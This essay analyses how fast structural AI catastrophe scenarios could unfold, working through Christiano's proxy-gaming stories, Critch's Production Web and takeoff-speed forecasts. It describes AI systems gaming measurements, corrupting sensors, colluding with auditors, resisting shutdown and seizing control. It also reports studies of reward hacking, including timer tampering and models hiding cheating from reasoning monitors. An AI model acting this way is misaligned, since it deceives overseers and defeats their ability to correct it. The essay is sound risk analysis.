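# How much time structural AI failure stories need to unfold

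## What it means for an AI failure story to take time

In writing about AI risk, a structural failure is a catastrophe that comes mainly from incentives and interactions among many actors, rather than from one machine's plan or one person's mistake. Firms, governments and markets each have sensible reasons to hand more and more work to AI systems, and at some point people can no longer take it back. Most of these accounts read as slow stories, unlike the older one in which a single superintelligent machine escapes from a laboratory.

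Three kinds of story dominate the literature. In 2019 and 2021, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a world that runs on AI systems that pursue proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what people want, such as less reported crime in place of less actual crime. The measurements improve while people lose track of what is really happening. In 2021, Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, imagined a Production Web, a network of automated companies that trade with each other and eventually need no human input. His slow version of the story takes several years and his fast version less than two. "Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, argues that as AI replaces people in running the economy, culture and the state, people could permanently lose their influence over all three.

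If these stories need decades, fast AI progress may settle the outcome first. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, described how in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026). If AI improves very quickly, one or a few governments or companies may at some point control what happens next. Many AI systems might compete and trade afterwards, but the choice made at that point would already have determined the future. Lifland also thought slower paths were plausible, but less pressing because people could deal with them later. That ranking makes sense only if structural failures are slow, because people could not put off dealing with failures that unfold in three or five years.

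### Four speeds

People who call an AI scenario slow or fast may mean any of four things, and much of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish them.

One relevant speed is how fast AI improves. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that progress at the AI company Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

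Diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, governments and households, happens at a different pace from the technology's development. A system that can do an accountant's job changes nothing at a firm until the firm has bought it, connected it to its books and given it authority to act. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks the gap between what AI can do and how widely it is used explains much of the disagreement over AI risk. *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) argues that many people who worry little about catastrophe now expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI across all domains, within a few years, but expect it to take a very long time to transform the world outside the computer.

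The need for factories, mines, power stations and chip plants also limits how quickly these stories can unfold. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discussed AI that runs its entire physical supply chain without human labor, physical or mental. Cotra considered it nearly imminent, while Lee believed it might never arrive. Their disagreement matters mostly for the final stages of the structural stories, when machines no longer need people, because a company can dismiss its managers long before robots can build a chip plant.

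The last factor is how quickly people notice a problem, agree on what it is and act on it. Voters, courts and legislatures follow schedules that were not designed for technology that changes monthly. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano doubted that risk assessment and governance were mature enough even to notice when things start to go wrong. AI could help people notice problems faster, by sifting evidence for regulators, more easily than it could help them decide faster.

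### Slow, fast and continuous takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. "Slow" usually means years and "fast" months or less, so a slow takeoff may fit inside one US presidential term. Cotra has proposed a more tangible measure. It counts how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics make in each calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work in them. Even on the slow view, the world becomes unrecognisable within years of that point.

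Progress can be continuous and still be fast. It is continuous if it has no jumps, so that each system is only somewhat better than the one before. A quantity that doubles every month meets this condition, yet it grows about four-thousandfold in a year. Structural stories depend more on continuity than on slowness. Most are multipolar, meaning that many AI systems or owners hold power and none dominates, so rivals must have time to copy each other's advances. A quick series of small steps can allow that, but one large jump by a single laboratory may not.

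In 2023, Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described how an AI takeoff could be continuous and still short. In Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, capabilities rise continuously as training uses more computing power and algorithms improve. Davidson measured takeoff as the time between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. The second system might need anywhere from ten to a billion times as much effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as the first, most likely around ten thousand times. Two feedback loops shorten the time between them. Impressive systems attract money for larger training runs, and they also do part of the research that produces their successors. Davidson's central estimate was that takeoff would last about three years, with clearly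 superhuman systems following within another year.

The model also had to settle how far a few stubborn tasks can hold up all the rest. Economists handle this with a production function of constant elasticity. Take two kinds of work with equal weights, *A*, which machines can do, and *H*, which they cannot yet do. Output is then

*Y* = (½*A*^ρ + ½*H*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

At ρ = 1, either kind of work can freely replace the other. When ρ is below zero, each needs the other, and Davidson chose ρ = −0.5. If *H* stays at 1 while *A* grows from 1 without limit, the term in *A* shrinks towards zero and *Y* approaches (½)^(−2) = 4. Unlimited machine labour on half the tasks therefore raises output only fourfold, until machines can do the other half as well.

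Davidson's three years cover the time AI takes to become able to do the jobs, but not the time employers take to hand them over. The starting date has also moved earlier. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's model puts human-level AI at around 2040 with Davidson's settings, and in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on computing power and algorithms.

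Newer takeoff estimates use different milestones from Davidson's, so they are hard to compare with his. The AI Futures Project measures the time from the full automation of coding at a leading laboratory to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance that this takes less than one year and a 60% chance that it takes less than three. In the AXRP interview Lifland's median was two years and the 80th percentile was about ten. In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project made very fast takeoffs less likely in its model, because a laboratory must spend time training a new system before it can benefit from better software. The model still leaves out any speed-up in chip research and manufacture, which would make very slow takeoffs less likely.

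METR's report moved several forecasts again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that an AI good enough to replace all of a company's human researchers would likely arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. Christiano told Patel that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down. Ege Erdil, a more sceptical researcher, gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI more competent than any human expert in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so a failure story that needs thirty years runs well past that date too.

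### Uniform and uneven compression

Compression means running the same story in less calendar time, for example five years instead of thirty. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give the fullest treatment of how compression affects a society. They argue that AI capable of replacing human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. In their model, this requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold over ten years, slightly less than doubling every year. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Their conservative scenario, in which training runs stop growing and AI does not speed up its own improvement, still gives a ten-million-fold increase over the decade after AI matches human researchers.

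One objection is that research takes more than thinking. A million extra theorists wouldn't make drug trials faster or give a laboratory more microscopes. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could supply a century's worth of advances even if medicine stood still. That is a fair reply for technology as a whole, but it doesn't apply to a failure story, in which each step has to wait for the one before it. If the fourth step is the passage of a law or the retirement of a generation of engineers, progress in mathematics doesn't bring the fifth step closer.

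In one thought experiment, the years from 1925 to 2025 pass ten times as fast. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. If every process sped up equally, including Kennedy's deliberations, the same events would happen sooner. Such uniform compression would leave a failure story as likely as before.

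Real acceleration would be an uneven compression, in which AI and automated firms speed up but people do not notice problems, make decisions or pass laws any faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with a second thought experiment, in which the same century of technology arrives at its historical pace but every human is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They also quote Robert Kennedy, who took part in the missile crisis and thought a 24-hour deadline would have led to a course "quite different and filled with far more risks."

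An invented example shows why the distinction matters for structural failure. Suppose a story takes thirty years and lawmakers need five years to respond to each new problem, so they get six attempts. If everything is compressed uniformly into five years, each response takes ten months and they still get six attempts. If only the technology is compressed, they get one. Many of the hopeful replies to structural stories rely on trial and error, in which small accidents lead to public anger and then to better rules. Uneven compression leaves fewer chances for that to happen.

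A small case of this already exists inside an AI company. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses METR's finding to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms, so if AI has doubled the overall pace through software alone, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Algorithmic progress in turn depends on labour and on computing power for experiments. If these matter about equally, labour must have risen by the square of that figure, or four- to ninefold. Good ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones are used up, which raises the estimate to around tenfold. Anthropic's staff, asked informally, reported about twelvefold. Cotra compares this to a bubble in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside.

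In Cotra's arithmetic, making labour ten times faster only doubles the rate of progress, because computing power does not speed up with it. This is the bottleneck in Davidson's formula. The legislators and regulators who would have to respond are outside the bubble and still work at ordinary speed.

Human slowness can also protect people. Some failure mechanisms depend on slow human changes, such as employees forgetting how to do a job, voters ceasing to expect a say, or children growing up with different habits. In those cases, human slowness delays the harm as well as the response. Whether uneven compression makes a given story more dangerous therefore depends on whether the human-speed steps are part of the harm or part of the response.

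### The point of no return and the final harm

Every AI failure story has at least two answers to how long it takes, depending on which event one measures to. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI closely, complained that people who compare timelines often mean different events, and distinguished between the arrival of a capability, its first physical impact, visible takeover and everyone's death. Another such event is the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer in practice change the outcome. Mowshowitz thought it possible, though unlikely, that humanity would pass this point during 2027.

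In structural stories, the point of no return can come long before anyone is hurt. The companies in Critch's Production Web are beyond human control well before they use up the air and water that people need, and people under gradual disempowerment might live comfortably for a long time with no say in anything. A story could reach its point of no return in four years and its final harm in forty. Adoption and political response tend to determine when the point of no return comes. The final harm tends to take longer because it depends on physical construction, since machines must build what replaces people before they can do without them. So even if the final harm requires decades of building, people may have much less time to act.

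Christiano's interview with Patel describes a theft that would cause no visible harm on the day it happened. If a laboratory cannot protect its models and research secrets, China could steal a superintelligence that the laboratory is still developing. The laboratory could then no longer slow down, even if it saw its own systems going wrong, because a rival would have the same technology.

Dating such a point is hard because it depends on what people could still have done had they tried. Some stories also have no sharp moment when control is lost. In Christiano's 2019 account, people lose it gradually. It often helps to ask how much harm a shutdown would do. A government still has control of its automated logistics if it could shut them down and suffer only a bad economic quarter. Once a shutdown would mean hunger in the cities, the legal power to order one gives the government very little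 control.

### The compression test

The test is the same for each story and begins by listing the steps from the present to the point of no return and, separately, the steps from there to the final harm. Some steps can happen at the same time, so a story's minimum length is the time taken by its longest chain of necessary steps that must happen in order. This may be much shorter than the total time for all the steps.

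The next task is to find the pace-setting step, the slowest step that the story cannot do without. A slow step may not qualify, because it may have a quick substitute. Suppose a story has people lose the ability to run the power grid because the engineers who understood it retire, which takes thirty years. The next step in the story requires only that nobody competent is left to take over. Mass dismissals would bring that about in two years, and a redesign of the grid that no human ever learned might do it in one. The thirty years are therefore the author's choice, perhaps made because a long span sounds sober or because AI was improving more slowly at the time of writing. If every step still causes the next without the dates, the mechanism does not need the time.

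Some AI failure stories need time because they depend on earned trust. People may hand a task to AI only after years of good results, which a short timetable doesn't allow. The story would then stall unless people hand over control before they have grounds to, for example because they fear a competitor will do so first.

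## Christiano's stories of AI that pursues what can be measured

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) offers two alternatives to the usual picture of a single runaway machine. In Part I, people gradually lose their influence to AI systems that do exactly what scores well on the available measurements. In Part II, some of the systems seek influence, and the gradual loss ends in a sudden breakdown. Both parts assume that nobody has solved intent alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what people want it to do.

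### Part I, step by step

The story begins with the idea that a goal is easier to pursue when results can be measured quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages, see which ones work and send more of those. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder, because no quick result shows whether the help worked. Similarly, it is easier to increase a client's wealth on paper than the client's real control over resources. Institutions already favour goals they can measure, and machine learning strengthens this tendency because a computer can search through far more strategies than a person can.

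Next, the proxies stop matching what people wanted. Profit is a fair measure of how well a company serves its customers as long as good service is the easiest way to earn it. A system that searches widely enough will find that it can earn more by manipulating customers, capturing regulators and eventually stealing. Police software designed to reduce complaints can hide police failures and intimidate the people who complain. Investors grow rich and try to use their money to change the world, but their advisers merely persuade them that they have succeeded.

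*Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) gives an example that involves no AI. US police departments use a system called CompStat to track crime and police activity, and its figures affect officers' pay and promotion. Cities became much safer at first, but then officers began to underreport crime. One year, New York's reported crime was down 80%, but officers said in interviews that the real fall was only about 40%. The deception came out partly because police officers can explain what they and their colleagues did. Clarke worried that an AI system that tampered with its own figures would be harder to catch.

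For a while, people can repair such faults by choosing a better proxy and adding a few restrictions. As the arrangement becomes more complicated, the repairs become too hard for people to work out, so they hand that job to AI systems as well. These systems also learn by trial and error and need a measure of success. A city that cannot tell whether its police software is hiding crimes might buy a second program to check the first, then judge the second by whether the number of scandals falls.

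By the last step, human reasoning can no longer compete. Millions of automated systems resist large reforms, because each pursues some simple goal that the reforms would set back. Many people sense that something has gone wrong, and populist movements push for change without knowing what to aim at. A state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Experts disagree about whether anything is wrong, since people are getting richer and the new forces look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that humans have lost control.

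Christiano doesn't date any of these steps. Clarke reads the story as one in which AI is responsible for a very large fraction of the economy. If so, the step that determines how long the story takes could well be the adoption of AI by firms and governments. It could also be the period when repairs still work, which lasts longer the more times something goes wrong and people fix it before they stop making the repairs themselves.

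### When every repair works

In 2021, Christiano wrote a second story that is mostly about those repairs. In it, society handles AI more competently than he expected, but the outcome is still worse than he expected.

AI systems first run factories, warehouses, shipping and construction, and soon they also design the factories and robots. Automated investors pay for the construction. Armies come to depend on AI because no human could follow a battle between swarms of drones. Before long nobody can judge a factory design or an investment by examining it, so people go by results, and they see that the products sell, their account balances rise, and their cities survive in war games.

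Accidents happen along the way. An AI adviser puts its client's savings into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter with no actual revenue. In one war game, the drones let the enemy take a city because they had found they could corrupt the city's communications to make everything there seem fine.

People fix all of this without much difficulty. They penalise the adviser when a fraud comes to light later, and they check the city by satellite. They audit the auditors and install so many cameras that corrupting one link no longer helps. The AI systems learn that anything people will eventually discover counts against them, and they stop doing it. When drones begin to steal and kidnap in ways that nobody can trace, governments successfully respond with new surveillance and bookkeeping that make someone liable for each attack, although no human understands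 how these measures work.

But each repair removes only the faults that somebody can find. After enough rounds, any faults left are ones that no sensor, audit or later investigation would reveal. By then machines have built most of the sensors, and the only way to learn whether a factory makes widgets or weapons is to ask another AI. People still have watchdog systems that look for danger. Some always report a threat but cannot demonstrate it in terms a person would understand, so people stop listening to them. In the end the machines corrupt the sensors, seize the data centres and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, while the records show only good news.

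For part of this period, people still understand the system well enough to shut it down. But a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, as its leaders can see from AI forecasts. The practical point of no return may therefore come while a shutdown is still technically possible. Every machine in this story is misaligned. Critch's Production Web starts from similar events, but Critch doubts that aligning each firm's systems would be enough.

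Unlike the 2019 essay, this story has a timetable. Christiano centred it on a world that takes three years to go from "kind of weird" to the singularity, the point at which technological change becomes too fast for people to follow. That seemed a bit fast to Christiano, who guessed 3 to 30 years, depending largely on what counts as weird. A much faster transition would make the story much scarier, and a much slower one would make it significantly less scary, mainly because people would have time to solve the problems.

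### Faults against repairs

Speed matters here because a system may find new exploits faster than people can fix the faults it exploits. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people need six months to notice and repair a fault. If the system finds one new exploit a year, they can finish each repair before the next exploit, but if it finds one a month, it will find six in the time one repair takes.

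If separate teams can work on different faults at the same time, the average number of unrepaired faults is the rate of discovery multiplied by the repair time:

1 per year × ½ year = ½

12 per year × ½ year = 6

In the slow case, no known kind of cheating is going on half the time, while in the fast case six kinds are always going on, though that number doesn't grow. Things are worse if a single regulator has to fix the faults one at a time. It can fix two a year, which is enough to keep up with the slow system, but the fast system's backlog grows by ten a year.

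If a new fault appears every month, people would have to finish each repair in about two weeks to get back to an average of half an unrepaired fault at a time. Courts and legislatures cannot work that fast, but software might. Faster progress therefore gives people a strong reason to automate the repairs, and in Part I they no longer understand what is being repaired once they have done so. They would automate because they were in a hurry, whether or not they had good reason to trust the repair software.

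The illustration depends on exploits getting past people. A pseudonymous critic of Part I doubted this in 2019, citing the mathematician George Dantzig, who invented the simplex algorithm in the late 1940s. The algorithm finds the best solution to a problem with many constraints, and Dantzig used it to plan a diet. The first result included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next result included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he settled for common sense. The critic argued that people quickly notice when a new method solves the wrong problem. That is often true, but Dantzig could check the diet before following it. People get no such chance with a system that acts on their behalf, especially if its mistakes are less obvious.

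Donald Hobson made a related objection in the comments on *What failure looks like*. A system that learns only by trial and error has to be caught many times before it finds a trick that nobody notices. Police software might make crime report forms longer, for instance, which would reduce reported crime until officials realised what was happening. Each public outcry would also make people more reluctant to adopt the next system. If Hobson is right, Part I would take many years, because the systems can learn to deceive people only from real public failures.

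Christiano's talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* suggests why they might need far fewer. Christiano describes how an AI could get a high score dishonestly by flattering the person who marks its work, writing code that breaks the tests, creating false logs, or compromising a server so that nobody can find out what happened. A system that understands people does not have to try these one by one, because it can predict that people will respond to each trick with more careful checks and that half-measures will fail. A penalty might then teach it to behave well or to cheat only where nobody will ever find out. Both avoid the penalty equally well, and Christiano did not know which one training would produce.

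In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes exploited flawed measures of its performance. On a set of automatically scored AI research tasks, o3 exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 runs, or about 30%, in some cases by tampering with the timer meant to measure its program's speed. On a larger set of mostly software tasks, it exploited the scoring in only 8 of 1,087 runs. One likely reason for the difference is that o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks.

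Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), studied a model during its training on programming tasks. It learned to end a program early so that the tests never ran, and to mark tests as skipped. A second model that read the first model's written reasoning caught 95% of such cheating, compared with 60% for one that saw only the first model's actions. When the researchers penalised the first model for writing down an intention to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and often went on cheating.

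That is the worse of Christiano's two possibilities, and it happened within training, without years of public scandal. But cheating can develop especially quickly in programming, because a model gets its score within minutes or hours and can try again, whereas crime figures and company profits take months to come in. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how fast the problem could develop in a laboratory than of how fast it would spread through a police force.

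### Why people might not take control back

Faults that people miss for a few years are not a catastrophe if people can correct them later. Clarke's main criticism of Part I was that Christiano had not explained what would stop people from correcting them, and Clarke proposed five mechanisms that might.

Companies and governments that give up AI while others keep it lose out. People who profit from the systems lobby against regulation, as Facebook did when it spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019. The evidence is also ambiguous, since everything that people measure is improving. Society becomes dependent on the systems, and once most doctors and lawyers are AIs, the schools that trained human ones close. The AI systems may also resist correction, because a reform would lower their scores.

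These mechanisms need very different amounts of time. Competition takes effect immediately. The loss of skills could take a generation, and if the story depended on it, a short timetable would be reassuring. But Christiano later wrote that power-seeking by misaligned AI is the main way the problem becomes permanent (a reader quotes the remark in the comments on the 2019 essay). That requires AI systems to be capable and widely used, but people don't have to lose their skills first.

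Clarke's closest historical parallel is the colonisation of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there, and by 1872 the British had a large say in the country's future. Each Māori tribe had good reason to trade land for guns, since tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. Trade also made the Māori richer at first, and around 540 chiefs signed a treaty that they knew would bring more settlers. Once the British were strong enough, they broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war. The parallel shows how a people can lose control through a series of sensible bargains. It is a poor guide to timing, because the British needed decades to bring in settlers by ship, whereas a computer program can be copied without shipping anything.

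In an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan (2021), Christiano gave two simpler reasons why it may be hard to stop delegating to AI. First, if AI is by far the most efficient way to get things done, people who stop delegating to it have nobody else to delegate to. Second, if there are 10 billion humans and 100 billion AI systems of human ability, the systems can prevent the change. Christiano compared this to having ten bad employees for every person on Earth. By the time anyone finds out that the employees are bad, they may control the means of replacing them.

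The economist Robin Hanson thought this fear was mistaken. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), he cited the large economic literature on principals and agents, which studies what goes wrong when one person pays another to act on their behalf. Agents cause more trouble when they can hide what they do and when results are noisy, but economists have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble. Hanson asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and suspected that the child would do better with more capable ones.

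Christiano replied in the comments that the child's trouble starts when the king next door gets much smarter advisers. To keep up, the child must defer to advisers on matters too complicated for a child to follow, and gives up more influence each time. Christiano added that the standard economic models assume the principal is as perfectly rational as the agent, and that humans dealing with advanced AI would not be. Hanson answered that models with less rational principals exist and show no great increase in losses, and he asked for a model that showed one.

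Hanson's request for a model was fair, and a story about kings doesn't provide one. But Christiano's reply changes what the argument depends on. If advisers are dangerous mainly because of competition from neighboring kingdoms, the speed of Part I depends on how fast rivals adopt AI, and a faster race would make everyone hand over control sooner.

### Part II: from slow drift to sudden breakdown

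In Part I, the systems pursue the goals people gave them, but those goals were wrong. Part II adds systems with other aims. Machine learning tries a huge number of behaviors and keeps those that score well. An influence-seeking system will score well, because that is how it gains influence. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. Training adjusts a model a little at a time, so the model might come to pursue roughly the right goal before it was capable of faking good behavior. But once influence-seeking systems exist, they are hard to weed out, because giving more responsibility to systems that seem honest rewards the appearance of honesty.

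At first these systems behave well, because being useful is the best way for them to gain influence. Now and then one fails badly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears, or a police system seizes resources and resists being switched off. Such an event could be a warning shot, a small or medium accident that shows people a danger before it becomes irreversible. But if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium one.

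Eventually society depends on AI so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. From then on, influence-seeking systems no longer gain by behaving well. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes the first few failures. These put other systems in situations unlike their training, so more of them fail in turn, and frightened people make mistakes too. Christiano also describes a quieter version in which military leaders give an order and nothing happens.

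The breakdown may be over very quickly, but the dependence on AI that precedes it grows slowly, and that growth sets the pace in Part II as it does in Part I. In the takeover talk, Christiano guessed that people would probably be all right if every system trained with deep learning turned against them at the time of the talk, because AI was not yet running enough of the world.

In the comments, Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, questioned the breakdown. He argued that the most influential systems also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they ought to police one another. He compared the scenario to every world leader launching a coup on the same day, which is possible in theory but unlikely because they have no way to coordinate. Wei Dai, a frequent commenter on AI risk, answered that it could happen without much coordination, as in China's warlord era, when many military commanders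 seized power at around the same time. A year later Ngo lowered his confidence in the scenario, saying that Christiano had not explained which shocks people could recover from, or whether the AI systems would need to control the army. These omissions also make the timing impossible to estimate, because it depends on how much AI has to control before people can no longer recover.

### How fast Christiano expected it to go

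The 2019 essay has only a few sentences about speed. Christiano wrote that the problems are worse when progress is relatively fast, and that a fast takeoff can be a key risk factor. He added, "I'm scared even if we have several years," which treats several years as the less worrying case.

Readers often took the essay to describe something much slower, partly because it is known as a slow-takeoff story. Ben Pace's *Distilling the Discussion* (2020), a summary of the essay and its comments, explains that a takeoff is slow in this sense if the world economy doubles within four years before it ever doubles within one. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, which is several times the current rate and would be the fastest economic change in history.

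Christiano's wording also contributed to the misunderstanding. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long worked on AI risk, complained in the comments that such essays mislead readers into thinking that no robot armies seize control of the world. The news site Vox had already described Part I as a story of human irrelevance. Christiano agreed that there had been a misunderstanding about how the story ends, and called Part I misleading in one respect. It describes the last period in which people could still have prevented disaster, but to an onlooker that period "could be pretty brief." If someone has built a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures the energy of a whole star, by 2050, hardly anyone will care what happened in 2048 and 2049. Christiano thought the most misleading part was the last sentence of Part I, about human values as humanity spreads through the stars. In his account, a robot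 takeover would follow the loss of control by something on the order of a year.

Shulman doubted that the world of Part I could last even that long, because people who still had fairly well-aligned AI would use it to improve the rest and undo the damage, while people who had lost the power to do that would soon lose nearly everything. Christiano was more optimistic about the first possibility than the essay suggests, and thought it most likely that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. But if they failed, Christiano expected that they would still have prevented the crudest failures for what the fast-moving AI systems, at least, would experience as a long time. Neither described a process that needs decades of calendar time.

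In the interview with Filan, Christiano's best guess was that one to five years would pass between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete. The reasoning was that the price of a given level of AI performance halves in roughly a year. This matters little while AI does only a small part of the world's work, but once AI systems can replace workers and researchers, running twice as many of them is rather like doubling the workforce. Christiano accepted that bottlenecks would absorb part of the gain but did not think they could absorb enough to stretch years into decades. In Christiano's view, Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for the older story of a single runaway AI, would have seen a good chance of the change taking one month.

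In the same interview, Christiano gave only a 25% chance that AI would be doing most jobs within 20 years. That forecast had changed a lot by the time of Christiano's more recent conversation with Patel. The estimate of one to five years is a separate one, for how long the transition lasts once it begins.

### The same failure inside one laboratory

If takeoff is fast enough, AI does not have time to spread through the economy before the danger begins. Christiano wrote in 2019 that his expectations would then look more like the caricature of a single powerful system. He thought the basic problems would be "essentially the same" but would occur inside an AI lab instead of across the world.

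Much of the technical mechanism still applies when the setting changes from the whole economy to a laboratory. A laboratory that uses AI to do its research soon has more results than its staff can read, so they judge the work by two proxies, benchmark scores and whether the next model is better. When they find cheating, they fix the tests, and when there are too many tests to fix, they ask another model to do it. Influence-seeking systems score well in training for the same reason as before. Christiano argued that this danger exists whether the reasoning takes place in one computer or across a whole economy. Faults also appear and get fixed faster in a laboratory, inside the bubble that Cotra described.

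Most of the social mechanism is absent. No police force depends on the system, no medical schools have closed, and no investors are growing rich and arguing that all is well. Of the obstacles Clarke listed, resistance from the AI and competition remain, though the competition is now between rival laboratories. The public may get no warning shots, because only a few employees would see an accident, and they might have reasons to keep it quiet.

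The laboratory can switch off its own models without cutting off anyone's food or electricity, and it can retrain a faulty one without waiting for a new law. If control is judged by how much harm a shutdown would do, the laboratory keeps it for longer than the wider world does. But a manager who fears that a competitor is two months behind may still refuse to switch off or retrain a model.

An AI inside a laboratory also starts with less control. When things break down in the 2021 story, AI systems already run the factories, drones and surveillance. The laboratory system has to gain control of such things first, by escaping, persuading people to help or becoming so useful that its owners hand them over. Sceptics have always found this part of the older story the hardest to believe, and Christiano's account doesn't need it because AI is already widespread.

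So the claim that the problems stay the same holds for training but not for much else. In the takeover talk, Christiano made the weaker and more plausible claim that one could remove almost any single element of the scenario and still have some risk. Without broad deployment, the main cause of the catastrophe is one system in one organisation, and only the race between laboratories still makes it a structural failure.

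The laboratory version could also happen first and lead to the other. A handful of companies train the models that most firms use. If one of those models has learned to cheat only where nobody checks, every customer's copy has the same fault. Those customers could then have the correlated weakness of Part II as soon as they adopt the model, without the long series of repairs during which society was supposed to lose control of its direction.

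## Critch's Production Web: automated firms over several years

In Critch's Production Web, competition between companies causes more of the failure than it does in Christiano's stories, where the machines have the wrong goals. Each company has good reason to automate a little more than it did the year before. Critch published the story on 31 March 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which tells it in four versions, three slow and one fast.

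### From management software to a closed economy

The slow story begins with a new algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build management assistants, which analyze a firm's cash flow, working methods and messages to recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff and even settle disputes. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at many levels, sometimes including the chief executive. Firms that keep people in charge of most decisions begin to fall behind.

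The more automated a firm is, the faster it can agree a deal and the more deals it can handle at once. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of society-wide AI risks, retells the story and explains that a firm that wants to trade quickly will prefer partners that also run without people. Automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities therefore trade more and more with each other. They are joined by a new kind of manufacturer that can use robots to build almost anything, given materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity.

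Together these companies can operate with no input from anyone else. A mine might sell ore to a smelter, which sells metal to a robot factory, which sells robots to the mine, and none of those sales requires a human customer. One company then adapts the software to do engineering, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the workers at most of these firms, and the workers have left with generous retirement packages.

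Governments find the companies hard to track. The companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail in ordinary money. Board members cannot tell whether their own companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. Lawyers can't make a case under competition law because they would have to show that consumers are worse off, and consumers are getting plenty of cheap goods.

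Eventually everyone agrees that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, but by then the factories are everywhere, well defended and necessary for people's basic needs. The companies no longer have to please anyone, and they gradually use up or destroy resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. In the retelling by Critch and Russell, even a successful shutdown at this stage brings decades of economic disruption and possibly famine.

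### What changes between versions 1a, 1b and 1c

The story above is version 1a, in which software takes over management first. In version 1b, the first product is a coding assistant, and engineers find that it can do nearly all their work. Some firms use it to write negotiation software, since they still have to make deals with customers and suppliers. One of them later builds a program that decides what the firm should make next. Events since 2021 look more like version 1b, because the speed-up METR estimated at Anthropic is in research and development.

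In version 1c, human institutions resist more. Some banks automate to handle the flow of transactions. Governments demand regular reports on what the companies spend, how the spending serves their business aims and how those aims will benefit society. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and those countries' exports and incomes boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. When people ask officials to shut the companies down, governments find they could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

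All three versions end the same way. It doesn't matter whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, as long as both eventually do. Banks can drop out of the system or automate themselves, and either way people stop tracking where the money goes. The pressure to produce more, faster and at lower cost is the same in every version.

Version 1c matters most for timing because its governments do respond. Their response fails because countries compete for the companies' business. More time would let governments negotiate common rules, but they might keep undercutting each other instead.

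### How long the slow version takes

The slow story gives only one length of time, the "few years" in which most of the companies replace their workers. Critch gives no timing for the spread of the management software and describes the loss of farmland and water only as gradual. The text allows for decades before or after those few years but doesn't require them.

Critch and Russell use the same phrase for a different step. In their retelling, machines become able to do almost any human job within a few years, and employers then gradually take advantage of this. Their version separates what AI can do from how widely employers use it, and leaves open how long adoption takes.

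The story also has a turning point that the people in it can hardly perceive. The companies go from helpful to harmful so gradually that nobody can organise a collective response until it is too late. Here slowness makes the harm more likely, because there is never a week in which things suddenly look worse. If the story took five years, the change would be harder to overlook, although cheap goods and large severance payments would still make it hard to object to.

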